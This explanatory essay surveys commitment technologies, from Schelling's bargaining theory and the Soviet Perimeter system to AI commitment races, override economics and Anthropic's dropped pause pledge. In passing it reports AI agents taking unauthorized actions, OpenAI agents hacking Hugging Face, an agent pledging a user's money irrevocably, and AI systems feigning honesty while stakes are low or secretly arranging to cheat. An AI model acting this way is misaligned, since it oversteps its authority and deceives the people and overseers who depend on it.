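# Commitment technologies and the safeguards against automatic enforcement going wrong

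## What commitment technologies are and how they backfire

A commitment technology is a device or arrangement that prevents an actor from departing from a stated course of action, or imposes a heavy penalty for doing so. Examples range from a deposit with an escrow agent to a missile system that fires back after an attack even if nobody is left alive to give the order. Both exist because promises and threats change other people's behaviour only when those people expect the speaker to follow through. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a commitment *credible* when the other actors believe that its maker will carry it out.

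Many commitment devices add automatic enforcement. When a specified condition, called the trigger, is detected, a penalty or other action follows without a new human decision. Automation makes a commitment more believable because nobody has to find the resolve to carry it out, but it also means there may be nobody in a position to notice that the condition had not actually been met.

### The power to bind oneself

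The modern account of commitment comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), whose thesis was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

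His main example is a house sale. The seller knows the buyer would pay up to $20,000, so if the buyer insists on paying $16,000, the seller can wait for him to give way. The buyer therefore makes an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

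Threats are a harder case, because the person who makes one often doesn't want to carry it out. Schelling argued that the threatener must arrange matters beforehand so that he would carry it out anyway. He concluded that the more certain the response is, the less likely anyone is to provoke it. This holds only if the other side knows about the arrangement and the device responds to real provocations and nothing else.

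The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for their Nobel prize, gives a simple model in which two countries dispute a piece of territory and each can mobilise its army or refrain. If both mobilise, war is likely and each gets 0. If both refrain, each gets *b*. If only one mobilises, it gets *a* and the other gets *c*, with *a* > *b* > *c* > 0. If Country 1 binds itself in advance to answer a mobilisation with probability *q*, Country 2 can expect (1 − *q*)*a* from mobilising and *b* from refraining, so it refrains once *q* ≥ 1 − *b*/*a*. With illustrative values of 4 for *a* and 3 for *b*, a one-in-four chance of retaliation is enough. This version of the model leaves out false alarms, and the Academy repeats Schelling's warning that investments in deterrence become dangerous when false alarms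 occur or when one side misjudges what the other wants.

### The parts of a device

A commitment device has four parts, which can fail separately. In the house sale, the *trigger* is a price above $16,000. To make the *judgement* that the trigger has occurred, someone has to establish what the buyer really paid. The *response* is the loss of $5,000. The *lock* is whatever stops the buyer from calling off the bet.

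Schelling had doubts about the commitment in his own example. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Such a contract often just moves the negotiation to someone else. Bets with many people would be harder to undo, since the seller would have to find and pay them all.

Locks also differ in kind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is about how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive advantage gained through AI. It distinguishes costly signals, which convey an actor's intentions or change its incentives, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the unwanted action difficult or impossible. An *override*, meaning a power to stop, pause or change enforcement after the commitment has taken effect, is a deliberate way around the lock,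 and someone has to decide who may use it. That question has already come up for ordinary chat assistants. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), on AI agents in group conversations, concludes that the answer should depend on standing over the promise, not rank.

### What people want from them, and which ones exist

Commitment technologies are attractive because they let parties trust each other when they would otherwise have no reason to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of the problem, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if neither had. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best reply is to cooperate, so both do. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists several problems with the familiar ways of achieving this: legal contracts don't cover every case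 and cost money to enforce, reputation works only with accurate monitoring and patient parties, and a mediator may have interests of its own.

AI could fill some of the gaps. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system could commit to erasing private information after using it, whereas people cannot forget at will. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents that can develop AI or run AI companies could agree not to build systems above a certain capability without sufficient safety measures, if others did the same.

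Smart contracts are the clearest working case. They are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues (2023) describe existing commitment mechanisms as weak on privacy and integrity and open to manipulation by mediators or users. They add that devices built on cryptography already coordinate trading programs and similar software against opponents who stand to gain a lot of money. An AI agent can use a smart contract as a person would, by writing and publishing terms for the other side to check. According to Chan and colleagues, the main limit is judging whether the terms have been met. For example, a contract about the condition of a building needs a reliable digital source of information about that condition before the program can act.

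The Soviet Union built an automated weapons system, Perimeter, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were dead or cut off. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports survey experiments in which members of the public rated automated nuclear threats as more credible than non-automated ones, though the threats also had downsides for the country making them. It is less clear whether automated threats work better. In the second of the paper's two studies, the difference in effectiveness favored automated threats but was not statistically significant.

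People used delegates to make commitments before AI existed. Schelling described a buyer's agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, and an insurance company that fights a lawsuit its customer would settle, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. An AI agent could play either role, and could follow conditions too complicated for an ordinary contract. AI agents on the market already make promises, but these are only weakly binding. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent cannot keep, such as telling a customer that a colleague will call back when the agent has no way to make a colleague call. An owner can also escape a commitment trained into an agent's weights by switching the agent off.

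Tamper-resistant hardware builds a commitment into a physical object. Schelling mentioned the time lock on a bank vault, and trucks with a sign saying that the driver cannot control the alarm. In both cases, a robber has no reason to threaten the employee. Chips that would hold a company or a state to an agreement about AI are still proposals, as are the agents described in *Treaty-Following AI*.

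### Whether AI systems could commit to one another

Each of these devices binds an actor in one respect. A more ambitious possibility is that advanced AI systems could make themselves trustworthy to one another in all their agreements. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä examines ways they might do this. She asks whether each method suits a wide range of agreements, whether it depends on one particular AI design, and whether the deals it makes possible are worth more than the resources it requires. She finds that none easily passes these tests.

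Early writers on AI safety hoped that transparency would make cooperation possible. If two programs can read each other's source code, each can cooperate on condition that the other's code does the same, which game theorists call program equilibrium. Leskelä doubts that this fits systems produced by machine learning, which may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. A system could also rebuild itself to be readable after quietly changing something in its surroundings that lets it cheat later. A much larger system might arbitrate and vouch for the smaller ones, but it would need a vast advantage over them. She compares the problem to studying the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons researchers still mostly don't understand.

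AI systems can also establish trust indirectly. System A may trust B because they share components, and B may trust C because they have dealt with each other before, so A and C can make agreements through B. Such links depend on accidents of history. Repeated dealings also help, but a system planning for the very long term has good reason to be honest while the stakes are low, so its record gives little information about what it will do when they are high. A system can also delegate decisions to an agent with different incentives. For example, a manager whose only task is to keep a company in the market will respond to threats differently from an owner who wants profit. But if the delegate is another complicated AI system, it may be as hard to understand as the system it represents.

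That leaves automatic mechanisms simple enough for outsiders to understand. They cannot express most of the agreements worth making, and an owner may still arrange the surroundings so that the mechanism never fires. Leskelä expects that some pairs of systems will be able to commit to each other easily and others hardly at all. More recent evidence does not contradict her. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews work on games in which agents read or simulate each other's programs. It notes that language-model agents in these games both cooperate and deceive, and that the ability to simulate a partner can leave everyone worse off by making new threats possible.

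### Four kinds of evidence

Claims about these devices and their safeguards rest on four kinds of evidence. One is the controlled experiment, in which researchers vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. *Out of the Loop Again* varied the wording of nuclear threats, though its subjects were survey respondents, not governments in a crisis. Language models can also be subjects. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tells a model that the other party has signed a binding agreement with independent monitoring and heavy penalties. Such a test can measure only the response to a description of a commitment, since there is no working device behind it.

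A comparison of real systems with and without a safeguard must account for everything else that differed between them. An incident record proves that a particular failure can happen and often reveals the mechanism, but it gives no failure rate unless somebody also counted the times the system worked. An argument or model, such as the Academy's mobilisation game, shows what follows from its assumptions. Few AI systems with real powers of commitment have been around long enough to fail, so most of the writing about them is argument, and the incidents come from older machines.

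### How enforcement backfires

Hammond and colleagues treat the power to commit as dual-use, because whatever makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. The harms they list begin with threats and include commitments that go wrong even when no one means any harm.

A *misfire* is enforcement that starts although the condition it was meant for has not occurred. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the machine. The incident is well attested, but the system was not a full commitment device because it had no lock. The same failures of trigger and judgement could occur in a commitment device, and with a real lock the operators would not have had that minute to intervene. Leskelä cites Cold War near-launches with mundane causes,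 such as unusual weather, that the designers of the warning systems had not foreseen.

A commitment can also backfire when its trigger works as intended, because the world has changed or the person who set it misunderstood the situation from the start. Schelling illustrates this *rigidity* with a union whose leaders persuade the members that the company can afford a wage of $2. The leaders do this to make retreat impossible, and to let management, which would otherwise have offered $1.60, see that it is. If the company really is unable to pay $2, the strike goes ahead, and the leaders have given up the power to stop it. Chan and colleagues describe an AI counterpart in which an agent misreads its user's preferences and irrevocably pledges the user's money to a project the user does not support.

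*Extortion* becomes easier because victims pay when they believe the extortioner. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, would bring in more money if the attacker could guarantee to restore the files afterwards. That guarantee is a promise rather than a threat, and an honest trader could use the same device. Leskelä sees a natural limit on outright threats, because proving a complicated commitment takes some cooperation from the other side, and the target of a threat has no reason to cooperate. A kidnapper, for example, cannot hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostage. She makes an exception for crude automatic mechanisms, which anyone can verify at a glance. This exception weakens the limit, since crude mechanisms are also the ones that people already know how to build.

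When several actors can bind themselves, each may hurry to do it first. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, where an offer becomes final when signed but the other side learns of it only on delivery. If their letters cross, both are stuck with incompatible positions and there is no sale. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this idea to advanced AI. An agent that considers only consequences will give in to a threat already in place, so whoever makes such a threat first has the advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

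In his example, two AI systems each decide, early and separately, to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, each makes a demand it considers fair, and their commitments lock them into war.

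*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even intelligent systems may not see this coming, because the pressure to commit early can make them commit before they have thought enough. It also argues that the rarity of ruinous threats among people may not carry over to programs, since a program can alter its own code while people cannot summon lifelong resolve at will. Kokotajlo described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and they rest on argument alone. Schelling's letter-writers also have a reason for restraint that is missing from a pure race, because each knows that the other may already have signed and that signing now may bring deadlock.

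Linked commitments can *cascade*. Suppose several lenders use programs that sell a borrower's collateral when its price falls below a set level. One sale lowers the price, which triggers the next lender's program, and a small dip becomes a steep fall that no lender intended. Trading programs reacting to one another produced something similar in the flash crash of 2010. Designers would not find this problem by testing each contract alone, because each one works as written.

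A party that cannot change course can also be exploited by those who can. Hammond and colleagues give the light-hearted example of the restaurant chain Red Lobster, which offered "Endless Shrimp". Customers adapted, and commentators later blamed the offer for the company's bankruptcy. Hammond and colleagues add that an actor who uses the power to commit carefully generally gains from having it, which suggests that the problem is more the choice of commitment than the power itself. Third parties may lose even when a commitment works as intended. Chan and colleagues warn that agents which cooperate better with one another may do so at the expense of people outside the arrangement, including those less able to use the technology.

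### Proposed directions

Hammond and colleagues propose five lines of work. They want rules on where AI systems may make commitments and what kinds they may make, to keep humans in the loop when the stakes are high. They also want research on commitments that can adapt, for instance through agents that renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. Institutions such as agent identifiers, reputation systems and liability rules could build trust with less need for binding devices. Monitoring that protects privacy would let others check what an agent has done. Letting agents read or simulate one another would help them predict each other's actions, although this idea had yet to find a practical application in 2025.

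The first of these proposals has a difficulty that Hammond and colleagues acknowledge. Some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, so an actor who needs to be believed has a reason to hand the decision to a machine without a human override.

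## How much flexibility a commitment can bear

The case for leaving out a human override is often weaker than it looks. As in the Swedish Academy's mobilisation game, a threat can work without being certain, as long as anyone who breaks the agreement can expect to lose more than they gain. If the penalty is large compared with the gain, someone can cancel quite a few penalties, even some that were deserved, before breaking the agreement becomes worthwhile. A small model shows how many can be cancelled.

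### The price of an override

Suppose one party is considering breaking an agreement. It would gain *V* from the violation, but an automatic system would then impose a penalty of *D*. Each year there is also a chance *f* that the system detects a violation that never happened, which causes a loss of *L*. Now suppose someone can override the system to prevent such errors. This person stops a share *s* of the false triggers, but also a share *r* of the true ones, through misjudgement, sympathy or corruption.

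A violator then faces the penalty with probability 1 − *r*, so the commitment deters when

(1 − *r*)*D* > *V*

and the expected loss from misfires each year is

*f*(1 − *s*)*L*.

Suppose a violation brings a gain of 30 and a penalty of 100, and each year there is a 2% chance of a false trigger, which causes a loss of 1,000. Without an override, the average loss from misfires is 20 a year. An override that stops nine false triggers in ten reduces this to 2. The commitment still deters violations as long as *r*, the probability that a violator is let off, is below 0.7, so the person with the override could let off two violators in three.

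With a penalty of 35 instead of 100, the limit on *r* drops to about 0.14, so letting off one violator in six would make violations profitable. The same override still saves 18 a year, but with it in place the penalty no longer deters violations. How much flexibility a commitment can bear depends on the margin between the penalty and the gain. A designer who sets the penalty barely above the gain will find that any override ruins the threat, and may wrongly conclude that overrides always do.

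### Where the simple model breaks down

In the model, both sides are risk neutral, meaning they care only about averages. But a cautious party will hold back even when *r* is above the limit, and a leader with little left to lose may go ahead when *r* is well below it. Attitudes to risk also affect how much protection against misfires is worth. A loss of 1,000 once in fifty years averages 20 a year, but an organisation that would go bankrupt on losing 1,000 should pay much more than 18 a year for an override that nearly removes the risk.

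The model also assumes that *r* is known. Deterrence depends on what the potential violator believes, so a commitment can fail because outsiders think a strict override is lax. A secret override does not weaken deterrence until somebody finds out about it. Even the owner may have trouble estimating *r*, because a deterrent that works leaves few true violations to learn from. If the system catches only half of all violations, the expected penalty before any override falls from 100 to 50, which lowers the limit on *r* from 0.7 to 0.4.

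A more serious problem is that the violator may be able to raise *r* by putting pressure on whoever holds the override. If *r* starts at 0.2 and the penalty is 100, the expected penalty is 80, so nobody would attempt a violation that brings in 30. But if the violator can raise *r* to 0.8 by spending 5 on lobbying, bribes or threats, the expected penalty falls to 20 and the violator comes out 5 ahead. The holder also decides after the damage is done, when the penalty may hurt both sides and there are good arguments for mercy. One answer is to let the holder cancel enforcement only on the ground that the trigger was false, however unwelcome the penalty has become.

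Raising the penalty *D* to make room for an override also raises *L*, because a misfire in the example often inflicts that same penalty on an innocent party. If each misfire causes a loss of ten times the penalty, the figures are as follows.

| Penalty (*D*) | Limit on *r* | Yearly misfire loss without override | Yearly misfire loss with override (*s* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.14 | 7 | 0.7 |
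| 100 | 0.70 | 20 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 40 | 4 |

When *L* rises in proportion to *D*, an override reduces the total loss only if *s* is greater than *r*. The override multiplies the number of misfires by 1 − *s*. But to keep up deterrence, the designer has to raise the penalty from just above *V* to just above *V*/(1 − *r*), which multiplies the loss from each misfire by 1/(1 − *r*). Cancelling half of all penalties at random would not reduce the total loss, because the penalty would have to double to make up for it. The person who holds the override therefore has to tell false triggers from true ones better than chance. The evidence on how well people do this in practice comes mostly from operators of automated machinery.

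### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling had already argued that uncertain punishment can be useful. A state that uses nuclear weapons against another nuclear power invites its own destruction, so a plain threat to use them is hard to believe. But it can make what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance" by taking steps that raise the risk of a nuclear war neither side would choose. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, list several such steps: handing launch authority to lower-level officers, putting forces on hair-trigger alert, and making public threats that a leader would be embarrassed to abandon. Barring a mechanical failure, a person still has to decide to launch in all of these cases.

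This was true even of Perimeter, the best-known real doomsday machine, a Soviet system known in English as Dead Hand. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. It then checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If it didn't, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous. In the model's terms, *r* was the chance that the officer would refuse to launch.

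The risk of an accident strengthens a threat only if it depends on what the target does. If a false alarm is equally likely whether or not the target obeys, it gives the target no reason to obey and only makes the arrangement more dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might still encourage a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the crisis and the threatening side then switches the system off. If the system stays on, the target is still in danger after backing down.

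### Whether people believe automated threats more

The argument for removing the override depends on people finding a threat more believable when a machine will carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz, whose paper first appeared as *Out of the Loop Again*, tested this in three preregistered UK survey experiments, two with the public and one with Members of Parliament.

In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. One group of respondents read that Putin himself would make the final decision. Another group read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO attack, and that a computer would have the final say. Both groups also read that British and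 American intelligence had confirmed the order.

The first study surveyed 800 people in September 2023. Those who read about the automated threat rated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the human one. They were also more willing to back down, with 20% strongly opposed to crossing the line, compared with 10.9% in the other group. Even so, between 42% and 47% of respondents still supported crossing it. The automated system also raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. It did not significantly increase support for military spending, although Schwartz and Horowitz point out that attitudes towards Russia had little room to harden further.

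For the second study, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might well contain an override. The advantage in credibility remained, while the advantage in effectiveness was no longer statistically significant. This is the closest the experiments come to measuring how much an override reduces these advantages, but the test is indirect. The new text stopped ruling out an override without telling respondents that one existed. The wording also changed for both groups, and the two studies used separate samples five months apart. A direct test would describe the same automated system twice, once with a named person who could stop it and once without.

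The third study presented both versions of the threat, in random order, to 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. Their support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.02). Yet they estimated the probability of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, and they did not consider accidents significantly more likely with the automated threat.

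This result doesn't fit the simple model, in which only a larger or more likely penalty can strengthen a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the unfamiliar system and so tried to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it easier to justify a retreat to voters if a machine was involved. If the first explanation is correct, the MPs were not risk neutral, and some of the advantage comes from novelty and might fade as people get used to such systems.

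Automated threats therefore had some advantage in every study. They were both more credible and more effective in the first, only more credible in the second, and only more effective in the third. The studies left out the hardest part of Russia's task, which is proving that the system is switched on, because respondents learned this from intelligence agencies. A real government would have to prove it, perhaps by a demonstration, and would have trouble proving that it had kept no hidden way to stop the launch. A simpler way for a leader to gain some credibility is to state the threat clearly, which doesn't require handing the decision to a machine. *Out of the Loop Again* reports that explicit threats were more credible and more effective than ambiguous ones in the public samples.

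### Escape clauses, floors and the choice to sign

An override stops enforcement in a particular case, while an escape clause is part of the agreement and releases a party under stated conditions or in exchange for a stated payment or concession. Economists have used trade agreements to study why governments want escape clauses and why using one should require giving something up.

Suppose that keeping a promise costs a government 10 in nine years out of ten, and 200 in the tenth, when one of its industries is in trouble. Each year the government breaks the promise, its partner loses 50. If the escape clause is free, the government will use it every year and the promise is worthless. If the only way out is a penalty of 250, the government will keep its word even in the bad year, spending 200 to save its partner 50. A price of 50, paid to the partner as compensation, works better than either.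 The government keeps its word in ordinary years, because 10 is less than 50, and pays to escape in the bad one. Nobody has to investigate whether the year was bad, because the government's willingness to pay shows that it was. The clause may also persuade a government to sign if it knows that bad years will come.

Setting a price for leaving a commitment works less well when money cannot repair the harm. It also gives little protection against a party so rich that it hardly notices the payment. If the commitment guards against a catastrophe, there may be no sum for which the other parties would willingly release someone from it.

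A related problem in economics concerns an actor who faces temptation but also has real needs that nobody else can verify. An actor with complete freedom gives in to the temptation, but a fixed rule makes no allowance for the needs. When the temptation always pulls in the same direction, a floor, or minimum requirement, can work better than either. For example, suppose a household should save 30 in a normal year and 20 in a year of illness, but without any rule it saves 5 less than it should, or 25 and 15. Fixing savings at 30 is too harsh when somebody is ill. A floor of 20 leaves savings at 25 in the normal year and raises them from 15 to 20 in the year of illness. A floor can still be too high if an emergency is worse than its designer expected.

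AI developers have used escape clauses that depend on a condition and carry no penalty. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) described promises to have certain safeguards ready once a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay development if necessary. Karnofsky, who is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that early voluntary versions could release a company when some actor outside the commitment came close to building more capable models. This protects careful companies from falling behind careless ones. But in a voluntary policy, the company that wants to be released also decides whether the condition has been met. One release can also trigger others, because a leading company that has released itself becomes an uncommitted competitor to the rest.

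Commitments can also allow flexibility at the moment of signing. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race between developers who can work safely or unsafely at each step. Safe work is slower and costs more, while unsafe work risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. When that risk is below about 33%, the developers as a group do best by taking it. Above about 78%, they choose safety without any rules. In between, the group would be better off with safety, but developers who copy their most successful rivals drift into unsafe work.

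A regulator who punishes all unsafe work will help in the middle zone but suppress useful risk-taking in the low-risk one, and early in a technology's life nobody may know which zone applies. Han and colleagues propose instead that developers may pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both sides agree, and only those who break it face a penalty, which slows them down. In their simulations, this improved safety in the middle zone compared with punishment alone and avoided the excess regulation. The result depends on a narrow idea of the common good, because a disaster in the model harms only the developer who took the risk. If it also harmed the public, leaving developers free not to sign would be much harder to defend.

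### Locks of law, concrete and code

Governments already use commitments of very different strength. Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022) compares ways that current governments can bind their successors without changing the constitution. The climate acts of the United Kingdom and New Zealand each set up an independent body to advise and monitor the government. A later government could weaken these bodies by passing an ordinary law or cutting their budgets, but doing so would damage it politically. The commitment holds as long as that damage outweighs the gain from abandoning the policy.

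Physical objects are harder to undo than rules. As mayor of New York, Michael Bloomberg introduced rules requiring schools to teach music, which a later mayor could easily change. The council of Orange, a city in Australia, invested in a purpose-built conservatorium, which a successor would find much harder to abolish. The mayor of Providence in the United States promoted speed bumps, which bind his successors more firmly than a lower speed limit would. The drawback of this rigidity is that speed bumps also slow ambulances and can't be switched off in an emergency.

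Software can be stricter still. On the website stickK, people stake money on reaching a goal. They lose the money if they report that they failed, if a referee of their choice reports it, or if they don't send in a required report. Someone who reached the goal but forgot the report could lose the stake. *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* describes a hypothetical stricter version in which sensors check the result and nobody can revoke the contract. Someone who reached the goal could then lose the stake because of a faulty sensor, and no referee could correct the error.

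The same essay argues that people should have to deliberate more carefully before they create a lock-in, and that lock-ins need release mechanisms, such as an expiry date. Release is most important for code, because courts, parliaments and civil disobedience have less influence over a program that executes itself than over officials who have to carry out an order.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

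Little prevented Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from abandoning its promise to halt its own work. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied stricter safeguards to rising levels of AI capability. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaces its ability to follow its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this promise.

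It had proved hard to tell whether the trigger had been met. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risks were low, but passing the tests did not prove that the risks were high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

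The arrangement also gave the company a reason not to find that a threshold had been crossed. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic itself gave this as one justification for the change, because crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. In the model above, a larger penalty improves deterrence, but here the company facing the penalty also judged whether the trigger had occurred, so a larger penalty made the company more tempted to decide that it had not.

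The policy had contained an escape clause from the beginning, in a footnote, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, applied whenever another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

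Anthropic dropped the pledge mainly because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so Anthropic gave up the commitment before it ever had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

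Anthropic replaced the pledge with one unconditional promise and two conditional ones. It promises to maintain its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, all its leading competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has yet to match them. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it may also pause whenever it thinks fit, but this is not a commitment because other developers cannot plan around it.

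The old pledge may still have done some good. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous content, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own account, and nobody can tell what it or its competitors would have done without the policy. Still, it suggests that a promise can change how an organisation prepares, even if the organisation would not have kept the promise when the time came.

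Observers disagree about how much was lost when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would probably not keep. They still expect it to make the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to lower their own standards. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any AI company's safety promises as worthless.

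Much of this damage came from how firm the pledge had appeared. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. The escape clause was public, but many people who relied on the pledge had not taken it into account. If the clause had been prominent, the promise would have impressed people less, and they would have been less shocked when Anthropic later removed the promise.

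Later in 2026, AI companies did pause some of their work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which it trains its models. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw these pauses as a direct result of a public letter, endorsed by both companies, that sought a mechanism for slowing frontier AI development if needed. Both pauses came after an incident, whereas the 2023 pledge had used capability levels as its trigger so that a pause could come before one.

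## Rules on which commitments may be automated

The simplest safeguard against a misfire is a rule against automating a particular commitment. Such a ban suits cases where a mistake could not be repaired, and nuclear launch is the usual example. It also removes the need to estimate how often the trigger would fail.

A state that renounces automated nuclear threats may give up some power to deter, since members of the British public found such threats more believable than human ones. It will want to know that its rivals have renounced them too. How much it can find out depends on what outsiders can see, which differs greatly between a missile bunker, a drone and a ransom payment.

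### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners devised Perimeter in the 1970s, and it entered service in 1985. Once switched on, the system monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them, it checked its link to the leadership, and if the link was dead, the people in the bunker had authority to launch.

HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* describes most fully what happened if the link was still open, but its details need some caution because it is a page on a radio hobbyists' site that copies an earlier account. The system waited, probably for 15 minutes to an hour. If no further signs of attack arrived in that time, it shut down on the assumption that officials were still alive and could order a counterattack themselves.

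The last stage used command missiles, which carried radio transmitters. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, they would climb about thirty miles and broadcast launch codes to the surviving intercontinental missiles, which could then launch even if their crews were dead.

Writers disagree about whether a person had to approve the launch. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if an attack killed or disabled the top commanders.

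Later accounts put people in the bunker but differ on how many. West Hawaii Today (2012) published an essay about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who had visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. According to the essay, a handful of duty officers there might have had to decide whether to retaliate. Beudot mentions three officers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a Wired article, describes a single man with a launch button.

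The version with a crew is better supported, because Yarynich had seen the bunkers himself. Blair's word "automatically" still fits the final stage, when the missiles would have launched without a decision by the silo crews. In an ordinary launch, several of the people who pass on the order have a chance to question it. Under Perimeter, only one small group would have had that chance, and they would have known only that the sensors indicated an attack and that nobody in Moscow was answering.

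American observers could track a Soviet missile launch without being able to tell what had given the order. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles, fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Nine years later, Blair reported that the Soviets had been exercising their doomsday system.

### The case for a guaranteed reply

Yarynich thought it was "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret, since it could deter only an adversary who knew about it. But the system may also have had a purpose that did not require the Americans to know about it. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the Wired article, in which Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, said that it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain would be under less pressure to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

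A small calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a leader receives a warning of attack, which is real with probability *p*. If he launches at once and the warning is false, he has started a nuclear war by mistake, a loss of *W*. If he waits and the warning is real, he loses the ability to retaliate, which he counts as a loss of *R*. He will launch if *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or in other words if

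*p* > *W*/(*W* + *R*).

If he considers the two losses equally bad, he launches when he thinks the warning is more likely true than false. If a backup system would retaliate for him nine times out of ten, waiting risks only a tenth of *R*, so he launches only if he is at least 91% sure the warning is true.

The best argument for automating retaliation is that it can give leaders more time to decide. Perimeter did this because it could wait for up to an hour. An AI system that shortens the interval between warning and launch takes that time away. Speakers at a forum before a UN treaty conference warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis, as Karim reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026). If one side can launch within two minutes of a warning, the other side has a reason to prepare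 to launch even sooner.

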